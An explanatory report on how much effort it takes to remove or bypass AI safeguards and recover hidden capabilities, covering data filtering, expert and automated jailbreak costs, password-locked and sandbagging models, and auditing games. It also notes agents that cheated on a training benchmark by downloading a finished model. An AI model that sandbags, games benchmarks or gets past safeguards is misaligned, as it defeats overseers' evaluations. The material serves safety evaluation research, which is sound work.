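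Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims the way makers of safes do. A "TL-15" rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and doesn't cover other tools.

Later tests have corrected part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings for each attack rather than a few, apply the same tests to every defence, and check that the model still works. A review they cite found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result in tests by other groups is several hundred.

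Even a broad search covers only the kinds of attack someone has included. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to further training is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves may get past its safeguards using methods that take much less effort and leave the weights unchanged.

Developers of open-weight models have published few tests of what their models can do once the safeguards are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that leading developers test this rigorously. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published soon afterwards, is an exception.

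### Filtered training data holds out longer

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents used in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computing, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

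They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by unlearning and similar methods. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly broke the best of the other safeguards. This is consistent with the idea that the filtered models' weights held no hidden knowledge of the subject to recover.

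The amount of work in an attack depends on the number of examples in each step as well as the number of steps. In the newer test, O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps with 16 examples each, or 160,000 examples in all. Most of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR had 1,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 64,000 in all. The newer test therefore had ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples.

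The effort is easier to judge in money. The training took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. Wei and colleagues paid at most about $4.50 an hour for a slightly older processor. At that rate, the experiment shows that the filter withstood roughly $150 of computing. The attacker assumed in the gpt-oss study could spend more than 6,000 times as much.

No filter can raise the effort of unlocking a model above the cost of building an equivalent one. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack. At the same cost per token, repeating it without the filter would cost roughly $270,000, and probably less, since large training runs tend to use processors more efficiently. Training a leading model costs far more than most actors can afford, but training a small one may not.

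Computing may be the smaller part of the effort. The researchers already had a collection of about 24,000 documents on the right subject. Someone without one would need expertise and time to find and sort the material, and the experiment didn't measure either.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the weakness mentioned earlier, that a filtered model can still use material somebody gives it. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding "circuit breaking", extra training that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, stopped them from using the abstracts. But no model withstood further training combined with the supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much. That limits the harm, although a model could still explain a paper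 that its user couldn't follow.

The team tried to go further by training models on false statements about the hazardous subject, expecting this to make the truth harder to teach. Instead, the training often raised the models' quiz scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology.

These results come from the people who built the safeguard, and the history of TAR is a reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues averaged four training runs at a single learning rate, although Qi and colleagues had shown that the best run is the one that matters. Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely but did not include filtered models. The resistance is probably real, because it has a simple explanation and is much greater than with other methods, but no one knows how much it would shrink if another group searched widely.

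The models were also small, were not trained as chatbots, and were tested only on factual knowledge. AISI calls the early evidence for filtering promising but says it is still unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming knowledge that no developer would want to remove.

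### Expert hours to get past a closed model's safeguards

Strong safeguards on a closed model can leave its underlying capabilities fully intact. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off. Both took over a simulated company network with strong defences in every run they completed. The median run of the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

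For a customer of such a company, most of the effort of unlocking a hazardous capability goes into getting past the safeguards. AISI measures this effort as the time its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI stops timing when the model's answers are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

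Testers needed very little time to bypass models' safeguards in the UK AI Safety Institute's first published tests, in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that four leading models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers repeated simple attacks five times.

Since then AISI has published how long it took to bypass the safeguards of a few individual models, though it names only one of them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* compares two subject areas on one model. The newest figure is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its strongest safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's bypass worked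 on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks.

| Model | Subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, earlier release | biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, released six months later | biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| Unnamed, in Davies's talk | biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model | other harmful subjects | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | cyberattacks | 6 hours |

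The rows don't establish a trend. GPT-5.5 took less time than one of the older models, but it was tested on a different subject, and companies have put most of their effort into biology. OpenAI also changed its safeguards after the test, so the six-hour figure is for a version that customers may never have used. AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

The 40-fold rise between the first two models also reflects a difference in the kind of work. For the earlier model, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For the later one, the team took seven hours to invent a new bypass. In the terms used for smartcards, the first time is close to the effort of copying an attack, and the second is the effort of discovering one. Each was the least effort that worked at the time. But if somebody had published the new bypass, the next person might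 also have needed only minutes, at least until the company fixed it.

The hours measure the work of people who do this for a living, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The figures presumably don't include the team's years of practice or the tools it already had, and each comes from one team's attempt, so luck plays a part. Teams also get faster with experience, so if the same team still needs about six hours two years later, the safeguards have probably improved a good deal.

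A bypass also doesn't prove that the answers are useful. AISI warns that its measure doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

The strength of a model's safeguards seems to depend mainly on how much a company invests in them. In data from a public competition, AISI found that a model's general ability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

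An automated search can measure effort in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compared four models in July 2026. FAR.AI's software combined publicly documented techniques and counted a bypass as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Each model was tested with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, according to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

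| Model | Random search | Guided by experts | Estimated cost of the first bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 bypasses | 385 bypasses | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 bypasses | 231 bypasses | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | none | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | none | above $14,200 |

Expert guidance made each attempt about 12 times as likely to succeed on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and exclude the work of writing it.

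The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit for this kind of search, but other methods could cost less. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $600 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, although GPT-5.5 is an older model than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness between the two releases. Experts may also invent attacks that no combination of known techniques would produce. FAR.AI held back some attacks and says that a model with no bypass on its list is not certified secure.

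### Whether a few hours matter

One commenter on an AI safety forum guessed that about ten hours of effort would get past the safeguards of virtually any model, and argued that this is at most a minor inconvenience to anyone serious about building a biological weapon. Ten hours is half a per cent of the roughly 2,000 hours one person works in a full-time year, and a group could easily take longer than a year to build such a weapon.

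For a cyberattack, the bypass could cost more than the model's own work. If bypassing GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards took six hours, as it did for GPT-5.5, the expert's time would cost $600, compared with $168 for the model's work in AISI's simulation. But an attacker could spread that cost by using the same bypass against many targets.

The main reply to the commenter is that an attacker risks being caught during those long hours, because finding a bypass usually takes many failed requests, which the company can see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team sending thousands of automated prompts to one model before its safeguards failed. AISI lists detecting and banning malicious users among companies' safeguards, and FAR.AI describes a race between the attacker finding a bypass and the company noticing the attempts.

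How much the risk of a ban adds to an attacker's effort depends on how closely the company watches. Suppose, for illustration, that each hour of probing carries a 10 per cent chance of a ban. An attacker who needs ten minutes then has a 98 per cent chance of finishing before being banned, while one who needs ten hours has a 35 per cent chance. A banned attacker may only need to open another account, and keeps whatever they have learned. A ban becomes a serious obstacle if the company checks its customers' identities or reports them to the police.

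AISI's figures don't show how long a real attacker would need, because its experts work in partnership with the companies and probably have no need to hide. Their hours include the work of finding a bypass but not the extra work of staying unnoticed, so a cautious attacker might need several times as long. On the other hand, an attacker with one project doesn't need a universal bypass. AISI found that safeguard coverage was uneven even within a single subject, and that models answered some malicious requests without any bypass.

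Detection doesn't help with open-weight models, and it helps less with closed ones when attackers can choose between companies. Someone who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can turn to Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI's figures put the cost of getting past the safeguards at $58, compared with more than $14,000 for Fable 5. The stronger safeguards then matter only to the extent that the better-protected model is more capable.

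AISI defends strong safeguards on roughly those grounds. If the most capable models are well protected, defenders learn of a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and widely available, and companies and governments can use the time in between to prepare. On cyber tasks, that time may be no longer than four to seven months, which is how far recent open-weight models trail closed ones.

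## Predicting the effort without spending it, and how fast an estimate ages

Testers have limited time and money for each model, while a determined state could have hundreds of people work on one for years. Testers therefore need a way to estimate what a much larger effort than their own would achieve.

Some training shouldn't happen even if testers can afford it. A team that directly measured how much work it takes to teach a model to help with a biological weapon would have to collect the training data and produce the dangerous model, and someone could steal either. Predicting the effort from safer measurements would avoid this risk.

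The simplest way to predict the effort is to extend a curve past its last measured point, as Wallace and colleagues did when they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries. But if a model still scores zero when the budget runs out, the flat curve doesn't show how much more effort success would take, so researchers have looked for other signs.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

On some tasks, every model below a certain level of general capability scores no better than chance, and scores rise only above that level. Researchers call such abilities emergent. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict where scores would start to rise, using only models that still scored at chance.

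They relied on the finding that fine-tuning makes the rise begin earlier. A model that scores at chance when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better after training on several hundred. With more training data, even weaker models start to improve. The method has four steps:

1. Take copies of a model saved at intervals during pre-training, and rank them by their pre-training loss. A lower loss means a more capable copy.
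2. Fine-tune each copy on several different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data D, find the loss E(D) at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these results and extend it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

The curve that worked best was

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the data.

Snell and colleagues fitted it to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four harmless tests, the predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits).

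The researchers then removed the more capable copies to test how far ahead the method could predict. On exam questions from many subjects, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much pre-training compute as the best model needed for the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 for school maths, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. They cite OpenAI forecasts that reached about 1,000 times ahead in compute, but those were for abilities that had already begun to appear.

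They also tried the method on a difficult programming test, on which no LLaMA 2 model solved more than 0.16 per cent of the problems. It predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction.

These forecasts are about future models, whereas unlocking effort is about one fixed model. In principle, the same curve could be used to find the smallest D at which scores begin to rise for a model with a given loss. Snell and colleagues did not test this, and it would need more accuracy than they achieved. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that E(D) = 1.7 + 0.05 · ln D. A model with a loss of 2.0 then starts to improve after about 400 examples, and one with a loss of 2.1 after about 3,000. An error of 0.1 nats, which they counted as a success, would therefore make the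 estimated number of examples wrong by a factor of seven. Even at the correct number, the model would only be starting to improve and could still be far below a hazard threshold.

### Predicting how many examples a task needs

Je and Raffel (2025) studied the fixed-model question directly in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 harmless tasks, from law and medicine to customer inquiries, using 50 to 5,000 examples. The model needed only a few dozen examples to reach human level on some tasks and thousands on others. Its score before training didn't reliably show which tasks would need more examples.

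The predictor uses gradients, which training software can calculate for any example. An example's gradient gives the direction to move the weights to make the correct answer more likely. If the gradients of different examples point the same way, learning from one should help with the rest, but if they conflict, the model will probably need many more examples.

To apply this to a new task, they run the model on up to 2,500 questions without answers and keep the 10% it is least confident about. They obtain correct answers for 32 of these, measure how closely each pair of gradients agrees, and take the median. A straight line fitted to the other 29 tasks converts that median into a predicted learning curve.

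The method's stated error of 8.6 per cent is in the area under the learning curve, not the number of examples. The area is measured on a scale where 0 means no improvement until the data runs out and 1 means immediate success. A baseline that assumed no improvement before 5,000 examples had an error of 39.1 per cent.

By the paper's formula for the curve, if the predicted area is 0.5, reaching 80 per cent of the possible improvement takes about 900 examples. It takes about 500 if the true area is 0.086 higher, or 1,400 if it is 0.086 lower. An error of less than a factor of two would be very good for a safety estimate.

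The method assumes that the model reaches human level, or at least its own ceiling, within 5,000 examples. On two broad exams, the model was still below about 75 per cent of human performance after 10,000 examples, and the predictions got worse. For a hazardous task, testers may mainly want to know whether the model can reach the threshold at all. They also have to refit the straight line for each model family, which means first fine-tuning a model from that family on many tasks.

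But those tasks can be harmless, and calculating gradients doesn't change the weights. A tester could therefore apply the method to a hazardous task without creating a dangerous model, although someone would still have to write 32 correct answers. Je and Raffel did not try the method on a hazardous task.

### Looking for faint knowledge

A model may have weak traces of a fact it normally gets wrong. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether such traces predict how fast the model learns the fact. They used 800 medical terms, each with an arbitrary code number from a standard catalogue. Before training, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each code 50 times, with some randomness in the answers, and counted a fact as faintly known if at least one answer was right.

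The researchers then trained the model on all 800 pairs for 20 passes. Its ordinary answers were right for 2.8 per cent of the terms at the start and 71.9 per cent at the end. It learned the faintly known facts after 2.9 passes on average and the others after 11.4. Allowing for how common each term and code was in the medical literature, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a faintly known fact on any given pass as one of the others.

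This is a large effect from a test that takes little effort, and it fits the earlier finding that bringing out knowledge takes much less information than teaching it. But code numbers are an unusual kind of knowledge, because nobody can work them out by reasoning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi say that extending the method to reasoning or multi-step tool use is less straightforward, since a model doesn't learn those skills at a single moment.

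Training also made the model forget. In a parallel experiment with codes for genetic terms, the model knew 43 codes at the start and got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. Someone teaching a model a long procedure may therefore have to keep reteaching steps it could already do, so adding up the effort for each missing fact would underestimate the total.

Fifty samples can easily miss rare successes. If the model gives the right answer once in a hundred tries, there is a 60 per cent chance that all 50 samples are wrong. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The chance of success on each try usually differs between problems, so the average success rate can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts at 100 problems. With 100 tries at each, it will solve about 63 of them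 if every problem has a 1 per cent chance, but only one if it always solves that problem and never solves the others.

Kazdan and colleagues estimate how the chance of success on each try varies across problems, and spend most of their samples on the hardest ones. With 10,000 samples in total, they predicted the results of a much larger experiment, which used 10,000 samples for every problem, more accurately than earlier methods did. They assume that each try is independent of the last, so an attacker who learns from failures would probably need fewer tries than the method predicts.

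### From harmless tasks to hazardous ones

Only Kazdan and colleagues, whose data include a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, used any harmful material. They predict how likely a model is to comply with those requests after many tries, which covers refusals but not practice or knowledge the model lacks. The three methods that involve fine-tuning have been tried only on harmless tasks that were not chosen as proxies for hazardous ones. The logistic curve for the number of trained parameters has the same limitation.

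Applying these methods to a hazardous task assumes that pre-training covered the hazardous subject about as well as the harmless ones, but data filtering is meant to prevent that coverage.

It also assumes that the hazardous task behaves like a single skill. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a model has to combine many skills, as gpt-oss had to in the simulated network attacks.

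Researchers could test these assumptions fairly safely. They could choose an obscure but harmless laboratory technique with many steps and few public examples, predict how much training a model needs to learn it, and then do the training. If a method failed this test, its predictions about weapons capabilities would be hard to trust.

### Why an estimate ages when the weights don't

The tools for modifying a released model improve even though its original weights stay the same. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reported that the adapter method LoRA had already cut the number of parameters trained when fine-tuning GPT-3 by a factor of roughly 10,000, apparently without loss of performance. Combining LoRA with quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning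 by a factor of 15.

They also described ways for people to share the work. In one experiment, training over connections 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Other researchers had merged a model trained in a particular language with one trained for a particular task, and the merged model could do the task in that language. People can therefore use the altered versions in circulation to make further ones, even if none of them is dangerous alone.

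Since then, AI agents have started to take over some of the skilled labour. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 processor to train small open-weight models, without human help, for seven harmless tests. The table shows the average scores.

| Who did the training | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained models) | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9 |
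| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 | 23.2 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

The agents were far behind the developers overall, but sometimes beat them on narrow tasks. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Someone trying to unlock a hazardous capability may need only one narrow skill.

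In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the same model's score on a programming test from zero to 37.3 per cent in 9 hours and 20 minutes. The agent cost $4.62, and the processor would have cost up to $28 at the rental prices Rank and colleagues assumed. At the $100 an hour used earlier for skilled work, the whole run cost less than 20 minutes of an engineer's time.

These gains are partly superficial. Untrained models averaged 18.1 per cent when their prompts included a few worked examples, so some of the training may only have taught the models the answer format. Some agents also cheated, for instance by downloading a finished model instead of training one, though that method would work for someone who just wants a dangerous model.

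A company can refuse to let its closed model help with hazardous training, but an open-weight model has no such supervision. GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026, scored 13.9 per cent in a single set of runs. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, published in October 2026, compares three systems that automate post-training, each with one processor and 10 or 20 hours.

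### How quickly 1,000 GPU-hours shrinks

In *LLMZero* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for fine-tuning, single training runs on two of the tasks took between about 370 and 2,100 GPU-hours. An effort of 1,000 GPU-hours is therefore about the size of one such run.

Suppose the effort halves at a steady rate. If the first estimate is U₀ and the halving time is τ months, the effort after t months is

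U(t) = U₀ × 2^(−t/τ).

With a halving time of six months, 1,000 GPU-hours becomes 250 after a year and about 63 after two. The six months is an assumption for the sake of the example, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Halving time | GPU-hours after 1 year | GPU-hours after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63 | 4 |
| 6 months | 250 | 63 |
| 12 months | 500 | 250 |

The total cost in dollars may fall more slowly than the amount of computing needed. At $3 per GPU-hour, the computing costs $3,000 at first and about $190 after two years. If the job also takes 40 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, the total falls only from $7,000 to about $4,200. Once agents can do the skilled work too, most of the remaining cost could disappear quickly.

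Rental prices also change. The price Wei and colleagues used in 2025 came to at most $4.50 an hour for an H100, while Rank and colleagues assumed $2.50 to $3 in 2026. These two figures don't establish a trend because prices differ between suppliers, and a shortage of processors could raise prices.

Knowing what worked for someone else can save more than a fall in prices. For one task in *LLMZero*, a search through eight combinations of settings took about 4,900 GPU-hours in total. The scores ranged only from 0.372 to 0.396, and the combination with the highest score took about 400 GPU-hours. From the day the results were published, a reader could skip the search and use about a twelfth of the GPU-hours.

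Drops like that don't follow a smooth curve. Suppose the effort has fallen to 250 GPU-hours after a year, as predicted, and then someone publishes a method that needs a tenth of the computing. The effort immediately falls to 25 GPU-hours, a level the original curve would not have reached for another 20 months. In general, an improvement by a factor of g moves the curve forward by τ × log₂ g months, so the same improvement skips more months when the steady decline is slower.

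For an open-weight model, the computing required should only fall, because people can keep using old methods when new ones appear. For a closed model it can also rise, since the company can fix a weakness in its safeguards.

### Waiting for a better model

An actor may be able to wait instead of doing the work. Suppose a team would need a year to bring today's best open-weight model to a hazard threshold that a closed model has just reached. If open-weight models catch up in four months, the team could download one then and perhaps only have to remove its refusals. The one-year estimate for the older model could be accurate and still be of little use for predicting when the capability becomes available.

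In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. The estimate is the average gap between those two dates, and it rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

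The gpt-oss study shows how such a lag can make an estimate outdated. The released gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index, and o3, the closed model that OpenAI used as its safety benchmark, scores about 147. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, less than nine months after gpt-oss, scores about 152. The margins of error for Kimi and o3 overlap, and the index does not measure hazardous biology. But anyone looking for a model to alter in mid-2026 would have had little reason to start with gpt-oss, however much effort it took to improve.

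Open-weight models may lag by more than four months. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open models for testers may run them badly. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

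For a hazardous subject, the general lag could be misleading in either direction. If developers filter that subject out of the training data for new open-weight models, those models may be better at everything else but still lack the knowledge. An older, unfiltered model would then remain the easier starting point, and the effort needed to unlock it would still matter.

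## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

When an elicitation procedure raises a model's score from 10 to 50, researchers usually can't tell whether 50 is the best the model could have done. They can check the procedure by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. Because they know what the model can do, they can measure how much of the ability the procedure recovers and how many examples, attempts or working hours it takes. Donoway and colleagues used a similar idea when they taught a model a skill and then measured its excess description length.

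A natural measure of success, much like the share of the gap closed in the experiments on trained parameters, is

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score).

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two sets of examples. In the first set, each question came with a password and a good answer. In the second, the question had a wrong password or none, and the answer came from a much weaker model. The trained model therefore answers well when the prompt includes the password and otherwise imitates the weaker model.

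The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining bugs in programs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

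The examples had to be good to bring out the locked model's full ability. When they came from Llama 7B, an older model, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below its own full ability, no matter how many examples it was given. A tester with only mediocre examples could therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do, and the learning curve would not reveal the error.

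In another experiment, each subject had its own password. Training on 512 examples from one subject usually restored the model's ability in the others about as well as training on a mixture of subjects, although results on multiple-choice questions were uneven. The locks with several passwords were weaker to begin with, which makes this result look somewhat better than it is.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no good examples. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and then trained on the best 64. Fifty rounds took 32,000 attempts, whereas fine-tuning often needed only one example. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and fault-finding. It did much worse in maths, where the model was imitating a very weak model and so almost never produced a correct answer to learn from. Starting with a few mediocre examples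 often led to a high score in fewer steps.

As a check, the researchers trained the locked models on more of the weak model's answers, which should have left the locks unchanged or tightened them. Instead, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can loosen this kind of lock a little.

### A harder lock

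In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with a new kind based on circuit breaking, the technique O'Brien and colleagues had added to their filtered models. A password reveals the hidden ability in both kinds. The researchers tried to recover it with prompts, fine-tuning, and steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers.

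On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model, so a tester who relied on prompts would have badly underestimated its ability. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining techniques works better than using one alone, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

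A later test of the same two kinds of lock complicates that advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared standard prompts and fine-tuning with their own method, which trains only a small part of the network, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They choose that part by comparing the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms. The table shows the accuracy each approach reached on versions of the open-weight model Mistral. "Base" is the pre-trained model, and "instruct" is the version trained to follow instructions.

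| Locked model | Best standard prompt, % | Best standard fine-tuning, % | New method, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 58 | 39 | 52 |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51 | 21 | 52 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61 | 58 | 57 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28 | 34 | 39 |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning recovered far less than a prompt with five worked examples, roughly the opposite of the 2024 result. The difference may come from the locks. For multiple-choice questions, Greenblatt and colleagues had put a correctly answered example in each training prompt, so their model had learned to underperform even after seeing one. The number of training examples may also matter. Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of only 400 multiple-choice questions, and that format had needed the most examples in 2024.

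Fine-tuning also gave inconsistent results. The table shows averages over five runs, and full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model varied by about 17 points around an average of 28. No procedure did best on all four models.

### Looking for locked models without knowing which they are

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. A password-locked model behaves in much the same way, so researchers can use one to find out whether auditors would notice sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team alters some models and another team has to find out what was done. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model.

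*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of them locked and three honest. A locked model had to score at least 10 points higher with its password on at least one test. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

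A blue team of similar size then had 160 working hours to identify the locked models without training them, and another 80 hours in which it could use training. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After 160 hours, % | After 80 more hours, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | locked on many tasks | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | locked on hacking tasks only | 93 | 49 |
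| Baobab | honest | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | honest | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | honest | 95 | 95 |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was locked. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its probabilities because it could win only by putting at least 90 per cent on a locked model. But the team also ranked the models in the wrong order. In an easier practice game, with 40 hours and simpler models, the auditors had caught one of two locked models and raised no false alarms.

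The red team made Yew by padding a small Llama model with extra layers so that it looked larger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the auditors. Probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did point to Cedar. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

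### Recovery was easier than detection

Training worked much better. For each test, the blue team fine-tuned the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model, Claude Opus. On every test where the team tried this, Cedar scored higher than it had with its password. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points on InterCode CTF, a test that Wei and colleagues also used.

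Oak's password raises its score on that test by only 13 points. By the formula above, training recovered about 270 per cent of what the lock had hidden, so it must have done more than undo the lock. Training also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the small Llama model that the auditors used for comparison gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

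Detection was harder than recovery because a large gain from one example may mean that the model was sandbagging, or only that earlier tests had under-elicited an honest model. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the blue team's 240 hours would have cost $24,000, and the team still misjudged three of the five models. Whether the model was sandbagging hardly matters to someone who wants to use the ability, since they can train the model either way with one good example and a little computing.

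Two details make the gains look larger than they should. The blue team kept whichever stage of each training run scored highest on the test itself, so some of the improvement is probably luck. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 per cent after one example because their opponent always plays the same way, which lets a model win by copying the moves in the example, so those scores don't measure ability.

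The type of example mattered too. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover either model's hidden performance.

Oak's result seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that training on examples from one subject unlocks others, even when each subject has its own password. This is probably because the earlier models underperformed on every subject, so training on any one of them could correct a general tendency to underperform. Oak underperformed only on hacking, so training it on other subjects had no underperformance to correct. If a model hid only one hazardous ability, training it on a harmless proxy task might leave that ability hidden, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the model lacked it.

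### An ability that appears before prompts can show it

An ability can also stay hidden when nobody has locked it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on made-up pictures, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The training pictures showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The test was to draw a small blue circle, which requires treating size and colour as separate properties.

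The researchers saved copies of each model during training and tested them in three ways. With ordinary prompts, the models in some of the five runs began drawing small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. The other two methods, adjusting the model's internal activity and exaggerating the colour in the prompt, worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and neither worked much before that.

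Between 6,000 and 8,000 steps, a tester using ordinary prompts would have recorded a failure even though the model could already do the task. Exaggerating the colour takes no training and almost no effort, so the effort needed to unlock the ability fell from a large amount to nearly zero at about 6,000 steps, while the ordinary test score did not change.

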